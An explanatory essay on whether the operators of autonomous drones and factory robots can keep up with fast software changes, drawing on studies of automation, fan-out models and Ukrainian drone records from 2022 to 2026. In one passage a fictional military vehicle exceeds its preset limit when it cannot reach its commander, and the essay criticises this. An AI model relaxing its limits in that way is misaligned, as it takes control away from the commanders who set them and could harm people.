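# How fast military and industrial robots are changing, and whether their operators can keep up

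## What separates older autonomous machines from newer ones

An autonomous machine carries out some part of its task without a person directing each step. Navies had torpedoes that homed on the sound of a ship's propellers by 1943, and General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961. For decades afterwards, engineers wrote out in advance what these machines would do. More recently, armies and manufacturers have begun to use machines whose software comes from training on data, including drones that recognise a vehicle in a camera image and robot arms that handle objects that nobody specified in advance. The older machines remain in service, sometimes in the same unit or on the same factory floor as the newer ones. The people who supervise both kinds need to know what each machine will do, when it will fail and how to stop it. Whether they can learn this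 depends partly on how fast the machines are changing.

### Kinds of control

An automatic machine gives a fixed response to a trigger, as a landmine does. A person steers a remotely controlled machine over a radio link or a cable. A semi-autonomous machine does parts of the job alone and leaves certain decisions to a person. An autonomous machine works out its own steps towards a goal once someone has set the goal and started the machine.

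Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cite the Red Cross's view that no clear technical line separates automated from autonomous systems, and they treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They also warn against confusing two meanings of "autonomous". In moral philosophy, an autonomous being makes choices and can answer for them, while in engineering the word means only that a machine executes a process without someone directing it at that moment. No robot now in service is autonomous in more than the engineering sense.

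The most widely used definition for weapons comes from the US Department of Defense. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The same policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, therefore does not class a "fire-and-forget" bomb as autonomous, or a loitering munition (a drone that circles before it strikes) waiting to hit a target that a person designated. The department's definitions date from the January 2023 edition of the policy. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the policy and required a review every year after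 that.

Much depends on what "select" means. An operator who marks one tank on a screen has clearly selected it. But if the operator sends a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley, they have arguably selected a group, while the software picks the individual tank.

Taken literally, the definition also covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines, which Lundgren and Wood point out have existed for decades. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". The primer is referring to a narrower group of weapons, which use sensors and algorithms to identify a target independently, including where jamming has cut communications. That excludes landmines. Governments have also benefited from the choice of definition. A British definition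 of 2017, since replaced, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed the defence ministry to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Whether autonomous weapons are new, or already common, therefore depends on the definition used.

Some scholars define autonomous weapons more narrowly. Under a 2022 proposal by Taddeo and Blanchard, which Lundgren and Wood take as their main example, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this requires weapons to learn on the battlefield, which would make them impossible to test properly and so illegal from the start. The objection seems overstated to me as they put it, because under the proposal they quote, a weapon "may also" be able to change its own rules but need not be.

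A machine has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement or action, and a human on the loop if it can act without approval while a person watches and can intervene. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, although many readers think it does. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can satisfy the rule by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

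Military planners expect the human role in targeting to change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future.

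### Autonomy belongs to functions

Navigation, recognition, grasping and target selection are separate functions, and engineers can automate any of them without the others. A machine may therefore be autonomous in only some respects. A warehouse robot may find its own way across a building but be unable to pick anything up. A welding arm may follow a seam to within a fraction of a millimetre but carry on welding when the part is missing, because it cannot recognise parts.

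US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix (establish the location), track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood want definitions to name the steps that a machine performs alone, because the risks differ from step to step. They are much less concerned about software that tracks a vehicle after a person has identified it than about software that finds the vehicle and then hands the tracking to a person, who becomes involved only after the most important judgement has been made.

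The functions can be spread across several machines. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking these functions should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, an inventory of drones would miss much of the autonomy in a modern force.

### Four generations of military machines

Early autonomous weapons included defensive systems that follow programmed rules. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, protects ships from missiles with a radar and a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun. The radar detects an object, a computer compares its speed and course with conditions that engineers set, and the gun fires if the object meets them. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can halt the gun, but does not approve individual bursts because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. The US Army's Patriot air-defence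 system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also uses programmed rules to classify what its radar detects and can launch interceptors automatically.

Remotely piloted aircraft put people back at the controls. The Predator first flew in 1994 and carried missiles from 2001. A crew on the ground, often on another continent, flew it by satellite link, studied its video and decided when to fire. Its autopilot could hold a course, but the aircraft did not select targets.

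Drones with terminal guidance, many of them now in use in Ukraine, automate the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds and chooses a target in the camera image and locks on to it. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link.

Some weapons are said to choose targets themselves. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in a mode that needed no data link to an operator. The manufacturer has said that an operator must order each attack, and the panel's report did not establish that any drone had picked out a person unaided. Investigators could settle such a case with an operator's screen or a software log, but usually not from wreckage, since a drone looks the same whichever mode it flew in.

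The newer weapons differ from the older ones more in the surroundings they must handle than in their degree of autonomy. Phalanx selects its own targets, but the Predator, which is fourteen years newer, selects none. Phalanx looks for fast objects heading for a ship across open water, and a few numbers are enough to describe them. A drone that must tell an army truck from a farmer's truck, half hidden by trees, has a much harder problem, and nobody has written reliable rules for solving it.

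### Four generations of industrial machines

The Unimate, a factory robot that General Motors installed in 1961, lifted hot metal castings out of a machine by repeating a stored sequence of movements. Arms of this type still do a great deal of industrial work. They are surrounded by a fence or cage because an arm repeating a stored path will hit anyone standing in its way. The barrier also makes supervision simple, because operators don't need to predict the arm's next movement if nobody can enter while it runs.

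Collaborative arms let factories remove some of those fences. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold its first in 2008. The arm limits its speed and force and stops when it meets unexpected resistance. It usually still follows a programmed path, so it differs from older arms mainly in how it responds to contact.

Mobile warehouse robots automated navigation. Robots made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, reading markers on the floor to track their position. Central software assigns the routes, and the worker recognises and grasps the items.

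The most recent generation runs on a learned policy, which is control software trained on data instead of written as explicit instructions. An early example is RT-2, a vision-language-action model that Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produces the robot's movements. Google DeepMind started with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then trained it further on recordings of robots at work. An engineer had to specify every position for a Unimate, whereas a user could ask RT-2 for an object by name and the software worked out where it was and how to reach it.

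### Why a learned policy is harder to know

A programmed machine follows instructions that a person can read. Suppose a ship's gun fires when an object's speed exceeds one value and its course passes within a certain distance of the ship. An engineer can find those two conditions in the code and trace what happens at each threshold. This is laborious for a large program, and reviewers miss things. Rules that are easy to read may also be wrong for the situation. But when the machine misbehaves, an investigator can usually find the line responsible.

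A learned policy is a network of millions or billions of numbers rather than a set of written instructions. A training procedure adjusts the numbers little by little until the network's outputs match the examples. No single number stands for "truck" or "do not grip the blade". Engineers can read all of them and still not know what the robot will do with an unfamiliar object until they test it.

Trials give a weaker kind of knowledge. If a machine fails with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. So after 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that conditions in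 service match those in the test. An enemy will try to make conditions differ, and they may also differ in a busy factory.

The same shift has taken place in military software that doesn't control physical machines. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), decision-support programs, in use since the 1970s, once relied on elaborate hand-built decision trees, but developers now train them on large amounts of data. One attraction is that developers can retrain the software as circumstances change.

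Newer robots are easy to update, but an update can surprise the people who work with them. It replaces a file and leaves the arm, camera and control panel unchanged, yet a robot that used to lift a box from the sides may now reach over the top, where a colleague is used to resting a hand. Updates to ordinary programs can also cause surprises, but an engineer can compare the old and new code to see which lines differ. Comparing two trained networks may show only that nearly every number has changed slightly, which reveals almost nothing about behaviour. Test results for the old network may therefore not apply to the new one. For weapons, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* can require another senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithm changes substantially.

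Most machines combine learned and conventional software. A drone may use a trained network to recognise vehicles and conventional code to keep itself level, and a factory can put a programmed speed limit on a robot controlled by a learned policy. Engineers can inspect the code for the limit line by line, but they cannot inspect the policy that way. A policy trained on data does not necessarily keep learning in use. Developers commonly fix it before release, and it then stays the same until the next update. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that kept learning in the field almost certainly could not pass the testing that the law requires.

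### Three gaps

Complaints that operators are "falling behind" their machines can refer to quite different things.

A capability gap is the difference between what older and newer machines can do. Engineers can measure it by giving both the same task with no operator present. The gap matters most where several generations of the same type of machine are in service at once.

An understanding gap is the difference between what an operator believes a machine will do and what it does. Psychologists call the operator's belief a mental model, and researchers can test it by asking people to predict the machine's next action and then running the machine. A machine's age is a poor guide to the size of the gap. A crew can badly misjudge a forty-year-old air-defence system, while a worker may predict a new robot's actions well if it does one narrow job.

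The pace gap is the difference between how fast a robot changes and how fast people can test it and train its operators. Suppose a supplier updates a robot's software every month, a full round of tests takes six weeks, and operators take a course once a year. Testers will report on a version that has already been replaced, and operators will work through about a dozen updates between courses. Whether this does any harm depends on what the updates change. Twelve updates to battery management may not affect how operators expect the robot to behave, but a single change to how it responds to a raised hand could immediately make every operator's expectations wrong.

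## Why faster change might weaken human control, and why it might not

The worry that robots may change faster than their operators can keep up builds on an older argument that automation can make human control harder even when the machine never changes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

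### Skills that fade without practice

An engineer who automates a plant gives the computer the work that engineers can specify and leaves the operator the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires a skill that the operator no longer uses. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only monitored the plant for a long time may have slipped back to the beginner's level, and may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has mostly gone wrong by then.

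Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once has no such time. General knowledge of the plant fades too. The first supervisors of automated plants had usually run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the new systems relied on skills that later generations would lack. The same could happen with drone pilots. Those who learned before terminal guidance can finish an attack by hand, but later recruits may never have done it.

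Watching is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same intuition that the computer was supposed to improve on.

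All of this could happen in a plant that stayed the same for twenty years, but frequent change makes it worse, because a veteran's experience may no longer match how the machine behaves. Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But a simulator of last year's version may teach the wrong reactions, and no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody knows about yet. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. If the system keeps changing, its owner has to make that investment repeatedly.

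### Changes that the operator does not see

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on years of research into how airline pilots work with cockpit automation. Much of the trouble involved modes, which are settings that determine how the automation behaves, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Pilots choose many of the modes, but the autoflight system can also switch modes because of its own logic, earlier inputs and sensor readings. If the crew misses the switch, they go on expecting the old behaviour.

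Crews generally noticed such a mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

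A software update mainly affects the operator's mental model of the robot. It doesn't necessarily make the robot act more independently, and it could improve the feedback the operator gets. Frequent updates should therefore weaken control most where displays are already poor, and much less where the robot clearly signals its next movement.

Airlines struggled to train pilots even though their aircraft changed slowly compared with today's drones. Woods and Sarter paraphrase training managers as complaining, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Instructors taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots can learn that way if the system stays the same for long enough. When teaching methods improved, competition pushed airlines to shorten courses rather than train pilots better.

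But Woods and Sarter also found that these misunderstandings happened only occasionally in ordinary operations, mostly without significant consequences, and that few near misses and accidents involved them. Crews had learned to cope by avoiding certain features, warning one another about awkward ones and switching the automation off when necessary. This expertise usually made up for the clumsy design, but it was specific to particular systems, and some of the tricks would presumably stop working after a major change.

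### Combat at machine speed

Some military writers instead expect people to fall behind because of the speed of combat itself. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Kasapoğlu defines "hyperwar" as the use of AI, autonomous systems, sensors and software to compress the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to machine speed. He traces the term to a 2017 US Naval Institute article by John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur. Some Chinese military thinkers have written of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with decisions in combat. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, described the idea in a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security.

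The argument that faster change might weaken human control starts from the advantage of detecting and striking first. As sensors and software get faster, the person who approves each strike becomes the slowest part of the process. In this argument, one side removes that approval to save time, and the other then has to do the same or lose.

In missile defence, Phalanx has long fired without human approval. The case for removing that approval is less convincing for slower decisions, such as where to send a group of drones or which kinds of target to allow, since commanders gain nothing by saving five seconds on a choice they make hours ahead. Kasapoğlu himself writes that humans remain central in Ukraine, approving strikes in some missions and only supervising or stepping in at critical points in others. In his account of Ukraine's explosive boats, the need for rapid change favoured human control.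 Operators steered the boats by satellite link, and the first publicly reported attack came in October 2022, eight months after the full-scale invasion began. Kasapoğlu argues that keeping people at the controls let Ukraine adapt to the enemy and enter combat sooner than it could have developed and certified a fully autonomous boat.

How fast a machine reacts is also different from how fast it changes. Phalanx reacts faster than any person, but a crew that has worked with the same version for years can know very well when to switch it on. A slow delivery robot that gets new software every two weeks may still surprise people, even though they have plenty of time to react.

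### How many robots one person can supervise

Armies and companies both hope to have one person supervise several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a formula for how many, which they call the fan-out. It uses the neglect time, meaning how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and the time that one intervention takes:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ intervention time) + 1

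If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and each intervention takes 10, one operator can handle six robots, which is a fan-out of six. While the operator spends 10 seconds on one robot, the other five keep working, and each needs attention again 50 seconds after its last intervention ended.

If better software now lets each robot work alone for 190 seconds, the fan-out rises to 20. Each robot then gets three minutes of the operator's attention an hour, down from 10. The operator still makes 360 interventions an hour and is as busy as before. Unlike Bainbridge's bored monitor, the operator gets constant practice at intervening, but knows less about what each robot has been doing and may need that knowledge when one of them does something odd.

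The formula works best as a rough upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator must remember the state and abilities of every robot, so each intervention takes more effort as the team grows. People can also keep only a limited number of mental models active at once, which suggests that six robots of different generations would be harder to supervise than six identical ones. Longer neglect times don't always help. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves. An operator who does not trust a robot will also check on it early, however capable it is.

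Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, build this last point into a new model. They distinguish the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can, and predict that the achieved fan-out falls further below the robot's potential as the gap between the two grows. A software update could suddenly create such a gap. If it raised the true time from 50 seconds to 110, a fan-out of 12 would be possible, but an operator who kept checking each robot after 50 seconds could still manage only six. If the update instead cut the true time to 20 seconds, the same habit would leave each robot idle or in trouble for 30 seconds at a time.

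Researchers disagree about whether the basic fan-out formula overestimates how many robots one operator can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, predicted up to 67 per cent less capacity once they counted the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, however, found maximum team sizes equal to or above the fan-out estimate.

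### Two ways of falling behind

More frequent changes could leave operators out of date for more of the time. Suppose a machine's behaviour changes every U weeks and its operators need L weeks to learn each change. They are out of date for a share L/U of the time, or permanently if L is as long as U or longer. To use invented numbers, operators who need two weeks to learn each change would be out of date about 17 per cent of the time if the machine changed every 12 weeks, and all of the time if it changed every two weeks.

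Testers can fall behind in the same way when developers retrain a system every few weeks or months (Wood and Rebera, 2026, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*).

The calculation is pessimistic in some ways, because it counts every change as important and has operators start learning only when the new version arrives. If only one change in four affects anything they need to predict, a two-week cycle is in effect an eight-week one, and the share drops from 100 per cent to 25. If the supplier trains them before the release, the lag may disappear. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because operators may not know that anything has changed and so never begin to learn.

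A second illustration concerns machines of different ages working side by side. If each machine lasts T years and a new generation arrives every G years, about T/G generations are in service at once. For robot arms that last 12 years, with a new generation every two years, that is about six generations. For drones that the enemy destroys within weeks, the ratio may be below one, which in practice means about one generation, because most of the old drones are gone soon after the new ones arrive.

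So the two problems are worst for different people. A drone pilot may have only one current version to know, but that version keeps changing. A factory technician seldom has to learn anything new. With two weeks of learning every two years, the technician is out of date about 2 per cent of the time, but has to remember how six generations of arm behave and which one is on the other side of the fence. Faster training would help the pilot, while the technician would gain more from common controls and clear labels. Software updates can also reduce one problem while making the other worse. If a supplier installs the same new program on all six generations, the arms become more alike, but everyone has to relearn them all at once.

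### When nobody needs to take over

Bainbridge's argument is strongest for systems that must keep running while a person takes control, such as aircraft. If engineers can shut a process down simply and cheaply, she recommends making the shutdown automatic. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she considers a reliable automatic response necessary. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she holds that nobody should build the plant. A factory arm can usually just stop, so it may be no less safe if its operator has lost the ability to guide it by hand, provided that the stop works and people know when to use it.

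Automation can also take away the part of a job that people find hardest to learn. An FPV drone needs precise steering in the last seconds of its flight, often while jamming breaks up the video. If the radio link fails, the pilot cannot steer at all. Terminal guidance software takes over the steering in these seconds, and the pilot still practises choosing targets on every flight. It could therefore shorten the time new pilots need for training, the L in the calculation above, even as the software changes more often. However, if the software follows the wrong vehicle after the link has failed, no one can correct it.

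Automation also does not necessarily leave operators feeling helpless. Bainbridge cites a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues in which people reported less stress and better health when they could control the process well, whether by hand or through adequate automation. The study found only correlations, but they suggest that control through a machine can be satisfactory if it works.

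A stable interface can help too. Drivers don't need retraining when a manufacturer revises the engine software, because the pedals still do what they did before. A robot supplier could retrain a learned policy every week while conventional code around it enforces the same top speed, stopping distance and working area. Operators who rely only on those limits would have nothing to relearn. But an unchanged control panel can also hide a change that matters, as Woods and Sarter's pilots found with their modes. It protects operators only if the supplier has kept whatever they depend on the same, and has tested this. They may depend on things the supplier never promised to preserve, such as the side from which the robot usually approaches.

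### Limits that a commander sets in advance

In debates on autonomous weapons, the usual term for what people should keep is "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take this to mean that an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They object that such oversight gives up much of the benefit of autonomy and fails when an enemy cuts the link to the operator. They propose adapting mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. A commander would give a robot a purpose, limits, and a list of situations in which it must report back. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, based her version on advance directives, in which patients set out their medical care in case they become unable to decide.

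If this works, faster change matters less, since a commander needs to know a robot's limits but not how its latest software plans a route. Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of a ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one. The vehicle must report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and simply informs the commander. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to message the commander, fails, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

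Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the disciplined initiative that armies want from a good soldier. But commanders set limits in advance largely because they may be unable to communicate later, and in the story the limit stops applying just when communication fails. A 7 per cent detour with a stable patient does no harm, but a weapon that relaxed its limits on targets in the same circumstances could kill the wrong people. Weapons, at least, would need some limits that stay in force when the link is down, even if the mission then fails.

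Frequent updates are a problem for this approach too. The fictional vehicle was trained, tested and certified for this kind of mission in the months before the operation. If its software changed every two weeks, there would not be months for that. Hepworth and colleagues also say that commanders would need realistic training with the machines to understand their limitations. People would therefore still need training under delegation, though they would have to learn different things.

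### Familiarity, as with a dog

Nathan Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that armies already trust partners whose minds nobody can inspect, such as combat dogs. A combat dog may disobey or take fright, but an experienced handler can often sense when it is about to. Pet owners may trust their own animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood thinks users of opaque AI systems should see themselves as handlers and rely on long familiarity with the system. On this view, handlers need to know from experience what the machine does, but they don't need to read the millions of numbers in its learned policy. They remain responsible for deciding when to deploy it.

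Wood and Rebera add that people with good judgment can notice when a situation differs from what a system was built for, even if they do not know how the system works. They imagine object-recognition software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and the mistake does no harm. If the same software directs an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its radio link, nobody can step in, so the handler must foresee this kind of mistake before launch, whereas the guard only had to recognise it.

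Wood himself lists several differences between dogs and machines. A fault in one AI system may spread to many others over a network, whereas a frightened dog affects only itself. A machine's mistake is also more likely to indicate a general defect. He concedes that familiarity with a machine does not directly enable handlers to predict its behavior accurately, and that they also need some technical knowledge. Attachment to a machine can also put handlers in danger. Wood repeats a report from more than 15 years ago of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though armies buy such robots to keep soldiers out of danger.

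The comparison with dogs is weakest when a robot is retrained. A dog changes slowly, with its handler present, but a developer can replace a drone's recognition network overnight. The operator's sense of when the drone will go wrong may then be of little use. That sense surely takes more than two weeks to develop, so frequent updates would do more harm to it than to knowledge a person can get from a short briefing.

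Wood proposes involving handlers in training the system. They would see the data, watch the system make mistakes and try to trick it before it goes into service, then help investigate failures and have a say in any retraining. He also suggests pairing each handler with a program instead of a particular drone, and loading that program into each new airframe, so that the handler's experience is still useful after a drone is lost. A bomb-disposal unit with a few robots could probably work like this, but an army that trains thousands of drone pilots could hardly bring them all into the developer's laboratory. Most would have to rely on what a few colleagues learned there.

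## What records from Ukraine show about new drone functions, 2022 to 2026

A handler's sense of how a drone behaves goes out of date no faster than the drone changes. The war in Ukraine offers the fullest record of how fast drones have changed. Between 2022 and 2026 both armies added software that steers a drone into its target, navigates without satellites, recognises vehicles and, in some cases, chooses what to attack. Most of the figures come from ministries, manufacturers and soldiers, who may want their own equipment to look good or the enemy's to look threatening. Dates are more reliable than success rates, but a date may refer to a demonstration, a first use in combat or routine use, and these can be years apart.

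### Terminal guidance on FPV drones

Terminal guidance is meant to keep pilots from losing FPV drones in the last seconds of flight. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), portable jammers cut the radio link within about 200 to 300 metres of a protected vehicle, hills and buildings block the signal, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late.

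Russian forces began using machine vision in mid to late 2023 on the Lancet-3, a fixed-wing loitering munition, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own machine-vision drones in March 2024 and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year. By March 2025 dozens of manufacturers were working with one Ukrainian company's guidance module, and FPV drones were carrying it at the front.

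Progress was slower than these dates suggest. In 2024 and early 2025 both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which pilots steer through a cable that jammers cannot affect, partly because machine vision was not ready. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". It usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting within range of a target and then following it if it moved. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

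Yet the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes AI on FPV drones as "fairly standard issue", mostly in the form of terminal guidance. The article probably dates from autumn 2025, since it quotes an interview that Ukraine's commander-in-chief gave in August and its dated photographs are from February and April 2025. If so, terminal guidance on Ukrainian FPV drones went from demonstration to routine use in about a year and a half. The article also reports that most Ukrainian interceptor drones lacked AI, but by June 2026 the defence minister was describing an interceptor that worked mostly on its own.

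The software has also improved. Earlier versions followed a set of pixels and could lose a vehicle in shadow or behind trees, while newer ones recognise the vehicle itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using a drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres, which is 18 seconds of flight at 100 kilometres an hour.

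### Medium-range drones

The Molniya is a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that volunteers first built in garages. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, dates the first reports of its use in combat to May 2024. The first version flew 30 to 40 kilometres, and a later one flew up to 80. Every mass-produced version now has basic terminal guidance. The software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, but it does not distinguish a tank from a tractor. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 of the more expensive Lancets.

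Bondar is more cautious about some claims made for the Lancet. Its manufacturer credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian drone boats, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the final approach. Videos of successful strikes seldom show whether a person or software was flying the drone.

Ukraine's best-known medium-range drone is the American-made Hornet. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Azov, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, said his unit had been receiving Hornets for almost a year by June 2026. The basic model flies up to 50 kilometres. Azov modified it, tested the new version in early winter and first used it in combat in January or February 2026. It could soon reach 250 kilometres.

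Azov began publicising its attacks on Russian supply lines in mid-April, according to the Kyiv Independent. By early September, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The longer-range version therefore seems to have gone from first tests to use in the thousands in about nine months.

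It is less clear how many of the Hornets hit anything. Commanders told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that the Hornet had made successful strikes ten times as frequent in some areas. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Dividing this count by the number of Hornets would not give a hit rate, because the two figures cover different months, the count includes strikes by other types of drone, and analysts can count only the strikes they learn about.

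### Navigation and recognition

Long-range drones especially need to navigate without satellites because they have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide on the way into Russia. Software can locate a drone by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. CSIS described autonomous navigation as indispensable on Ukraine's long-range drones by early 2025. But operators still steered most of the final approach of the Lyutyi, a drone credited with up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Such a drone may be more autonomous while crossing hundreds of kilometres of countryside than in the last kilometre before its target.

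In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven jammers at once. A V-BAT then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and located an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets. In June 2024 Russian developers tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone said to navigate by stored maps and image recognition. They announced series production in May 2025.

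Target recognition software first ran on computers on the ground. In 2022 a team of Ukrainian volunteers trained software to find Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the cameras had much less to record, so the team switched to drone video, which showed vehicles at different sizes and from different angles. By early 2025 drones were carrying small recognition programs. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Ukraine had been sent tens of thousands of Bumblebee drones. The Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets, and the operator chooses among them.

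Target-recognition software still makes only broad distinctions. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that it could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Interceptor drones have an easier task because little else in the sky resembles a large attack drone. DroneXL (2026) reported in June that Ukraine's defence minister said one company had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. A person still selects the target and authorises the attack.

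| Function | First shown | First reported use in combat | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance on FPV drones | March 2024 | 2024 | About autumn 2025 |
| Terminal guidance on fixed-wing drones | 2023 | Mid to late 2023 (Lancet-3) | 2025 (Molniya), mid-2026 (Hornet) |
| Navigation without satellites | No clear date | By 2024 | By early 2025, on long-range drones |
| Target recognition on the drone | No clear date | By early 2025 | By April 2026 |
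| Target choice by the machine | No clear date | Mid-2024 (one unconfirmed claim), May 2025 (Russian drones) | Not established |

### Hit rates and recognition ranges

In the CSIS interviews, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This is the most widely repeated measure of progress, but CSIS does not give the counts of launches and hits behind it.

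CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a starting success rate of 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, it would be seven or eight times. The size of the improvement depends even more on which pilots are used for comparison. In the same report, CSIS gives success rates of 10 to 15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled operators. If guided drones succeed 70 to 80 per cent of the time whoever flies them, the software makes an expert only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful. That would still be a large gain, and beginners would gain the most. CSIS also reports that guided attacks often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One hit for every eight or nine drones is a rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, so this is probably the same estimate in another form and does little to confirm it.

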